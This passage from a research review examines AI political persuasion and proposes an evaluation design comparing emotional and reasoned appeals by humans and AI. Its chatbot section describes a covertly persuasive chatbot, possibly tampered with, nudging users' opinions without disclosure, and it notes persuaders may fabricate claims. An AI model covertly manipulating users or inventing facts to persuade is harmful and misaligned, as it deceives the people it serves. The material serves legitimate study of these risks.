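| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The human effect was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. An effect of 2 points is much less alarming than one of 13, though it is still impressive that a 14-minute conversation with a stranger left any trace months later. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that people had simply told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since few would keep that up for so long.

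The AI succeeded at raising money in the donation contest, but when participants could give again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their giving. This matters less to a charity, which keeps the original donation, than it would to a party that needs people to vote.

AI may also weaken opinions without reversing them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. It found no evidence that the AI's attempts to strengthen people's existing views worked. A campaign might therefore find AI more useful for raising doubts among the other side's supporters than for making its own more certain.

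### A chatbot that already has an audience

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to influence its users a little at a time without paying to reach them, and so could someone who had tampered with its model. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in their eight-week experiment. Compared with using an ordinary chatbot, eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and one conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved it by 21. Those figures come from a question with two possible answers. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, equivalent to 0.85 and 9 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. So the open conversation was about as persuasive as those in the *Levers*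 study, but the covert chatbot had almost no effect.

The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, or its arguments may have been too gentle to persuade anyone. Either way, the experiment resembles normal chatbot use much more closely than a survey does. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

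That seems right for the average user, but some people do ask chatbots directly for political advice, and they may be easier to influence than someone who only mentioned taxes in passing. A small effect can also matter if the audience is very large, as Tappin argues. If a chatbot had 20 million users who voted and it changed the minds of 1 percent of them, that would be 200,000 people, more than three times as many as Chen and colleagues estimated for an advertising campaign that reached half of American adults.

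### Labels, warnings and distrust

Outside an experiment, people may know or suspect that a persuader is an AI, and that someone has told it what to argue. Knowing that it is an AI seems to make little difference. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, Claude was exactly as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling a policy message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label.

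Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports research in which people who thought an AI had written an opposing argument were more open to it and less hostile toward the other side. Perhaps conceding a point to a machine feels less like losing an argument than conceding it to a person.

People resist more when they know that the AI is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested both kinds of disclosure on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them in the *Levers* study. A label had only a small effect. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. (The method pulls the estimates for individual issues toward the average, so they probably look more consistent than they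 are.)

A general warning can also make AI less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The researchers told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. This warning reduced opinion change by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 59 percent). Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no reliable difference, and the warning did not reliably reduce their trust in generative AI as a whole.

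In one of these experiments, the researchers randomly assigned GPT-4.1 to use either facts or emotional appeals. They found no sign that the warning's effect differed between these approaches, or across the 15 topics in the other experiment. The warning therefore doesn't seem to be a defense against emotional appeals in particular. But people read it just before the conversation, and it might have much less effect on someone who had seen it weeks earlier.

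Political opponents also have reason to issue warnings. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward the other party's sources. They also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party (Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi).

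This made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent), and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. Participants also wrote more and argued back more, much like the committed partisans in Taber and Lodge's research, rather than just ignoring ChatGPT to save effort, as someone might with an untrustworthy source. An AI that openly worked for a candidate would probably meet the same resistance from the other side's voters, although ChatGPT still changed many minds in this experiment.

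A campaign that uses AI may also damage its own reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about, where they disagreed with the campaign. Some read that they would talk to a human campaigner, and others to an AI chatbot.

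On seven-point scales, American and British respondents rated AI outreach more than half a point less acceptable than human outreach. They also thought worse of the organization behind it, by 0.55 points in the United States and 0.48 in Britain, and said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns in future. People also disliked openly persuasive outreach, whether it came from a human or an AI. They were reacting to a short description, so their reactions may change as they get used to talking to AI, or get worse if they start receiving many automated messages.

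Yet people were no less willing to talk with an AI than with a human. In Britain, those who usually avoided talking about politics responded relatively well to the idea of doing so with an AI, perhaps because it would spare them an awkward conversation with a person. A campaign might therefore use AI to reach some voters who wouldn't talk to a canvasser.

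## How should an evaluation measure emotional persuasion?

The existing experiments each leave out part of the comparison. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with debaters, people competed against AI, but every AI persuader was told to use facts. In the petition experiments, some models were told to stir feelings, but there were no human persuaders. A better evaluation would have both people and AI systems make both emotional and factual appeals.

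### The basic design

Researchers start by randomly assigning participants to four groups: human emotional, human reasoned, AI emotional and AI reasoned. Every persuader argues for the same position, such as a $15 minimum wage, and uses the same facts. Their messages are about the same length and arrive at about the same speed.

Keeping the facts the same for the emotional and reasoned persuaders is hard. If the emotional persuader uses 20 words to describe the dread of rent day, the reasoned persuader needs another 20 words to match, and using them for another statistic would give that side more information. Explaining how the existing facts support the conclusion would be fairer. A shared fact sheet for each issue helps, but participants will ask questions it doesn't cover, so researchers should also count the claims each side makes.

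To keep the lengths equal, researchers can use the formula with which Hackenburg and colleagues reset the AI's word target every day:

target for the remaining messages = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the human average, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. If people average 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first half of the study, its target for the second half is (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words.

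These limits deliberately remove much of the AI's usual advantage so that the evaluation tests who makes better emotional appeals, not how persuasive AI is without the limits.

If AI has a special advantage in emotional appeals, its lead over people should be larger for emotional appeals than for reasoned ones. Statisticians call this kind of difference between differences an interaction:

(AI emotional − human emotional) − (AI reasoned − human reasoned)

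The table works it out for three invented sets of persuasive effects, in points on a 0–100 opinion scale.

| Result | Human emotional | Human reasoned | AI emotional | AI reasoned | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

In result 1, the AI leads people by 4 points with both emotional and reasoned appeals, so emotion doesn't explain its lead. Both premises of the argument based on Westen's idea are still true, since emotional appeals work better than reasoned ones and the AI makes better emotional appeals than people do. In result 2, the AI has a 2-point advantage that is specific to emotional appeals.

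Result 3 has the same interaction, but here it arises because the people were bad at emotional appeals. The AI still persuades more with reasons, so a campaign would gain nothing by having it use emotional appeals instead. Researchers should therefore report all four averages as well as the interaction.

In two more groups, human and AI persuaders would choose their own approach, given the same facts and limits. This free-choice condition would show whether persuaders turn to emotion when nobody tells them to, and whether they choose well. In result 3, an AI that chose well would use only reasoned argument, so its emotional advantage would never appear in practice.

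A seventh group, the control, has a non-political conversation. Comparing the other groups with it shows whether an appeal persuaded people slightly or pushed them the other way. The control group doesn't affect the interaction, because subtracting its average from all four averages cancels out when the interaction is calculated.

### Testing emotional targeting

Researchers can measure targeting by comparing appeals written for the recipient with appeals written for somebody else. Participants first describe how they feel about an issue, and the AI writes an emotional appeal for each of them. Half read their own appeal, and the other half swap appeals with someone who holds the same opinion for a different reason. For example, a shopkeeper who opposes a higher minimum wage because she fears she would have to close might read the appeal written for another shopkeeper, who resents government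 interference.

With enough participants, both groups read much the same collection of texts, equally emotional and well written, so any difference in persuasion should come from the match between text and reader. In a conversation, researchers can swap only the notes the AI receives about the person, and the AI may detect within a turn or two that the notes are wrong.

A third group should read the AI's best untargeted emotional appeal. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, correctly targeted messages beat wrongly targeted ones but not untargeted ones, so targeting would have looked effective if the experiment had not included an untargeted group.

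These comparisons show whether an AI can target emotions, but not whether it does so better than people. To test that, researchers would need to have human persuaders write fitted appeals too, then compare how much fitting increases the persuasive effect of the humans' appeals and the AI's.

### Defining and checking the appeals

As O'Keefe advised, researchers should define each kind of appeal by its content. They might require every emotional message to name a feeling or ask the reader to imagine one, and every reasoned message to do neither. A message about the dread of eviction would then count as emotional even if the reader felt nothing.

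Someone then has to check that the messages fit the definitions, ideally without knowing who wrote them. Models can do some of this work. Chen and colleagues compared a model's ratings of chatbot conversations with a human's. The ratings correlated at 0.88 for the use of named evidence and numbers, but only 0.56 for appeals to morals and values, and 0.11 for hedging. A model can probably be trusted to count statistics, but people should check the emotional content.

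Researchers should separately measure whether the appeal aroused any emotion, by asking people in every group how afraid, angry, guilty or hopeful they felt. These questions should come after people have given their opinions, so that they can't influence the answers. O'Keefe found that researchers studying guilt appeals often used such ratings to confirm that the message meant to arouse more guilt had done so, but never reported whether the people who felt guiltier were more persuaded. That analysis would help show how the appeals work, although a correlation can't prove that guilt persuaded people.

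People's reports of their feelings can also mislead. In the donation contest, participants rated Claude above the professional canvassers on all seven psychological effects that Hackenburg and colleagues asked about, including emotional ones, although Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have given higher ratings for everything. A good check for emotional persuasion is therefore whether an appeal raises ratings of feeling more than ratings of how much people learned.

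### Using many messages and issues

A study that compares one emotional message with one reasoned message can't separate the effect of the type of appeal from the effect of the writing quality. Adding participants would only make the estimate of the difference between those two messages more precise. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) found that almost every choice about how to write a message helped in some studies and hurt in others.

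Suppose the true advantage of emotion varies across pairs of messages with a standard deviation of τ points. When researchers average the results from k pairs, the uncertainty (standard error) that comes from the choice of messages is τ/√k. If τ is 4 points, this uncertainty is 4 points with one pair, 1 point with 16 pairs, and half a point with 64 pairs.

The wording of an AI's replies varies within a conversation, but all the replies may still depend on one set of instructions. Researchers should therefore write several versions of both the emotional and the reasoned instructions. They also need to test many issues, because the AI's lead in the expert experiments varied widely between issues.

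### Choosing the human persuaders

The human persuaders should be good at the task and have a reason to try. For each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues paid debaters a bonus of £15 multiplied by the ratio of their persuasive effect to the AI's, so a debater 60 percent as persuasive as the AI would earn £9. An evaluation of emotional appeals could use the same formula with fundraisers, preachers and speechwriters.

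However, the interaction depends on which people the AI is compared with. Preachers may be much better at emotional appeals than at reasoned ones, which would make the AI's emotional advantage look small. Debaters might make it look large. The fairest solution is to recruit both preachers and debaters, have everyone make both kinds of appeal in a random order, and report the results for each profession separately.

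Participants in every group should also get the same information about their conversation partner. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that hints of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, so telling only some groups that they are talking to an AI could distort the comparison.

### Recording refusals, dropouts and false claims

A model told to frighten people may refuse, or agree and then write something mild. If researchers discard those conversations, they measure how persuasive the model is when it cooperates. To measure the effect that someone giving the instruction would get, they need to keep those conversations in the main analysis. Both figures are useful, and so is the refusal rate. Human persuaders may refuse too, and researchers should count their refusals the same way.

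Participants who leave early cause a similar problem, because those who remain may be unusually receptive. This may have happened with the letters from 2050. In two of the expert experiments, more people dropped out of the groups with human persuaders than out of the AI and control groups. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that the AI would still have outperformed the human persuaders under unfavorable assumptions about the people who dropped out.

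Researchers should also fact-check every conversation, since a persuader could win by making things up. In the debater experiments, the total number of claims was a better predictor of each group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims (*R²* of 0.89 compared with 0.75). If the emotional AI makes up more stories about evictions than the human does, researchers can't attribute its lead to skill with emotional appeals.

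### How many people would it take?

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting (δ) and on how much people's final opinions vary for reasons unrelated to the experiment (σ). Adjusting for people's starting opinions reduces this variation, and 15 points is a reasonable guess for what remains. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formulas:

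- To compare two groups: people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²
- To measure the interaction: people per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Measuring the interaction requires twice as many people per group as comparing two groups, because it combines four uncertain averages instead of two. It also requires twice as many groups, so the whole study has to be four times as large.

| Difference to detect | Two groups: people in each | Interaction: people in each of four groups | Interaction: total |
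|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,530 | 7,060 | 28,300 |
| 2 points | 883 | 1,770 | 7,060 |
| 3 points | 392 | 785 | 3,140 |

The free-choice and control groups would add to these totals. The guess of 15 points for σ may also be too low, since the confidence intervals in the expert experiments suggest somewhat more variation. If σ were 20 points, detecting a 1-point interaction would take about 12,600 people in each group.

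A study with about 1,000 people per group, roughly the number of conversations Hackenburg and colleagues had for each kind of human persuader, could reliably detect an interaction only if it were about 2.7 points or larger. The information prompt in the *Levers* study added less than that, 2.29 points. If a study of this size found no emotional advantage, there could still be one large enough to matter.

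Human persuaders would be the main expense. At 14 minutes each, the 14,100 human conversations needed to detect a 1-point interaction would take about 3,300 hours. At the £140 an hour that professional canvassers received, that comes to around £460,000. AI conversations are much cheaper, so it makes sense to run more of them. With 4,700 people in each human group and 14,100 in each AI group, the study would need a third fewer human conversations for the same precision.

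#### What clustering adds

The formulas assume that every conversation is independent, but one gifted canvasser may conduct a hundred of them. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per persuader and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between persuaders.

In the expert experiments, 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of skill among human persuaders within a group was only 0.7 points. With a σ of 15, ρ is about 0.002, and the correction adds 4 percent. If the same 56 people held 7,060 conversations, or 126 each, it would add 27 percent.

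People may differ much more in their skill at emotional appeals. To detect a 1-point difference reliably, the standard error must be about 0.36 points or less. If persuaders' effects had a standard deviation of 3 points, having only 56 persuaders would by itself give a standard error of 3/√56, or 0.40 points. More conversations with the same persuaders wouldn't reduce this, so the researchers would have to recruit more persuaders.

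Having everyone make both kinds of appeal helps here too, because someone who is persuasive in general raises both human averages equally. People still vary in how much better they are at one kind than the other. The same issue arises for AI, since four models are a very small sample and a result based on them may not apply to the next model.

### Opinions, actions and later effects

An evaluation should measure people's opinions, their actual behavior, and whether the effect lasts. Asking for an opinion just before and after a conversation can exaggerate the change, because people may think they are being invited to change their answer. Asking the first question a few days earlier would reduce this risk.

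Researchers disagree about whether they need to measure action separately. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared outcomes within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. In the petition experiments, however, the approaches that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. O'Keefe's evidence is much broader, but the petition experiments are closer to this evaluation because they tested conversations with AI. Leaving out a measure of real action would be risky while the two bodies of evidence disagree.

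Measuring actions takes far more people, however. If about 30 percent of participants sign a petition, the standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is 46 percentage points, and detecting a 1-point interaction would take about 66,000 people in each group. Detecting a 4-point interaction would take about 4,100, which is more realistic.

Lasting effects are also hard to detect. If 40 percent of an interaction remains after a month, detecting it takes at least six times as many people as detecting the original interaction (1/0.4² = 6.25). Some participants will also drop out. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, 2,782 of 4,055 people (69 percent) rated the issues again. The delayed result will therefore usually be much less certain than the immediate one, and researchers should say in advance how large a lasting effect they could detect.

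### Can ratings of persuasiveness replace opinion change?

Showing people a message and asking how persuasive it seems would be much cheaper. Supporters can cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of messages and their attitudes.

But that correlation doesn't show that ratings identify the more persuasive message. If agreeable people give every message a high rating and also change their opinions easily, ratings and opinion change will be correlated across people. Yet the emotional message could have an average rating of 7 out of 10 and shift opinions by 4 points, while the reasoned one has an average rating of 6 and shifts opinions by 6 points. A campaign that relied on the ratings would then choose the less persuasive message.

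An evaluation that uses ratings should check whether the message with the higher average rating also changes more opinions. In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages and found that the higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of them, which was not reliably better than chance.

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In two preliminary tests, people rated several short messages as more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then gave each of four messages to a separate group. All four made people more willing to follow the guidelines than no message did, but across three studies none consistently beat the standard one.

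Ratings may be especially unreliable for emotional appeals, since people may dislike a message that makes them feel guilty and still act on it. But ratings can still help screen out messages that are confusing or obviously clumsy.

### Can models stand in for people?

Using a model as a judge or simulated voter is even cheaper. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out that automated scores come from very different methods. A model may rate the text, a simulated listener may report its own belief, or a simple rule may check whether the listener made a payment. Other tests record only whether a model tries to persuade. People often treat these as measures of one ability.

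Some evidence supports using models as judges. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, used conversations from an online forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. The judge's effectiveness scores distinguished well between those replies and the rest. But the judge seems to have read people's responses too, since the researchers didn't test this score on a set of counseling messages that lacked responses. That would make its task much easier, because it could recognize that someone had changed their mind instead of having to predict it.

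Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models each played the poster and judged whether a reply had changed "their" mind. They were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The models also agreed with one another much more than with the humans, so averaging several models would not remove the error.

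The models differed from people particularly in how they responded to emotion. Purely emotional replies changed 41.7 percent of the human writers' views, but only 24.3 percent of the models' on average. An evaluation that used these models as its audience would probably underrate emotional appeals.

The human figure doesn't show that emotion works well, because half of all the replies in the sample were successful by design and the purely emotional ones did worse than that. They also made up only 1 percent of the sample, or about 60 replies, so the confidence interval for their success rate is roughly 29 to 54 percent. The writers chose their own approach, so the emotional replies may also have been weaker in other ways.

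The wording of the task also affected the results. All eight models became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to predict the writer's reaction instead of playing the writer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted an unsuccessful reply in 9 percent of its judgments, down from 38 percent, but wrongly rejected a successful one in 38 percent, up from 8 percent.

If a judge marks down emotional writing by the same amount whether AI or a person wrote it, the error cancels out when measuring the interaction between author and type of appeal. But the judge would still underrate emotional appeals relative to reasoned ones, and the error would not cancel out if AI and people write emotional appeals in different styles.

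Simulated voters can also be far too easy to persuade. Moore and colleagues tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. Against ordinary simulated listeners, it ranked second out of six persuaders, ahead of four leading AI models. One listener strongly opposed internet censorship at first, with a belief of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's arguments left that belief at 0.03, but the naive persuader's repetition moved it to 0.92.

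Moore and colleagues built a better simulated listener that keeps a record of related beliefs and updates them after each message. The naive persuader came last against it. Another model rated this listener's behavior about as humanlike as that of real participants (81 and 80 out of 100), but it was only slightly better than the ordinary listeners at reproducing what particular people came to believe. It would also be a poor way to measure how much emotion persuades people, because the researchers decided in advance whether each listener would respond mainly to logic, emotion or authority.

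Models can still help prepare an experiment, for example by drafting messages or finding instructions that fail. Before substituting a model for people, researchers should check, separately for emotional and reasoned appeals, that its ranking of new messages matches the ranking based on measured opinion change.

### Protecting participants

Evaluating emotional persuasion involves deliberately trying to upset some participants, so all participants need to know this before they agree to take part. The consent form can say that a person or an AI may try to change their opinion, that the conversation may be distressing, and that they can leave at any time without losing their pay. It does not need to reveal which group they are in. The warning will probably make every appeal less persuasive, but the comparison is still fair if all the groups read it. Moore and colleagues warned participants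 that the topics might be contentious and told them afterwards that they had talked with an AI.

Some emotional appeals should be off limits even if participants consent. Researchers can study fear by describing a real danger, without inventing a threat to someone's job or exploiting a recent bereavement. Human persuaders should also be free to refuse instructions they find cruel.

A debriefing at the end should explain who the persuader was, what it was trying to do and which kind of appeal it used. It should also list the false claims from each person's own conversation alongside the correct information. People in the debater experiments were bad at spotting false claims, so a general warning that "some statements may have been wrong" would leave participants to guess which ones.

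Correcting false claims immediately may remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure a month later, but waiting leaves people misinformed, perhaps during an election. The ethical choice is to correct the claims immediately and accept a less informative follow-up. Researchers could reduce this problem by checking the AI's messages against the fact sheet before sending them, so that there are fewer false claims to correct.

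Measuring real actions requires similar care, because people who sign a real petition, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, give their details to a campaign. After the debriefing, participants should be able to easily withdraw a signature or take back a donation. Researchers can record the action before participants reverse it.

A collection of emotional appeals, labeled with the people they worked on, would be well suited to training a more manipulative model. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most transcripts from the expert experiments for this reason and because they often contained personal information. They published 24 example conversations and measures computed from the rest. Withholding the transcripts makes it harder for outsiders to check how the researchers classified the appeals. Independent reviewers could instead examine them on a secure system that prevents copying.
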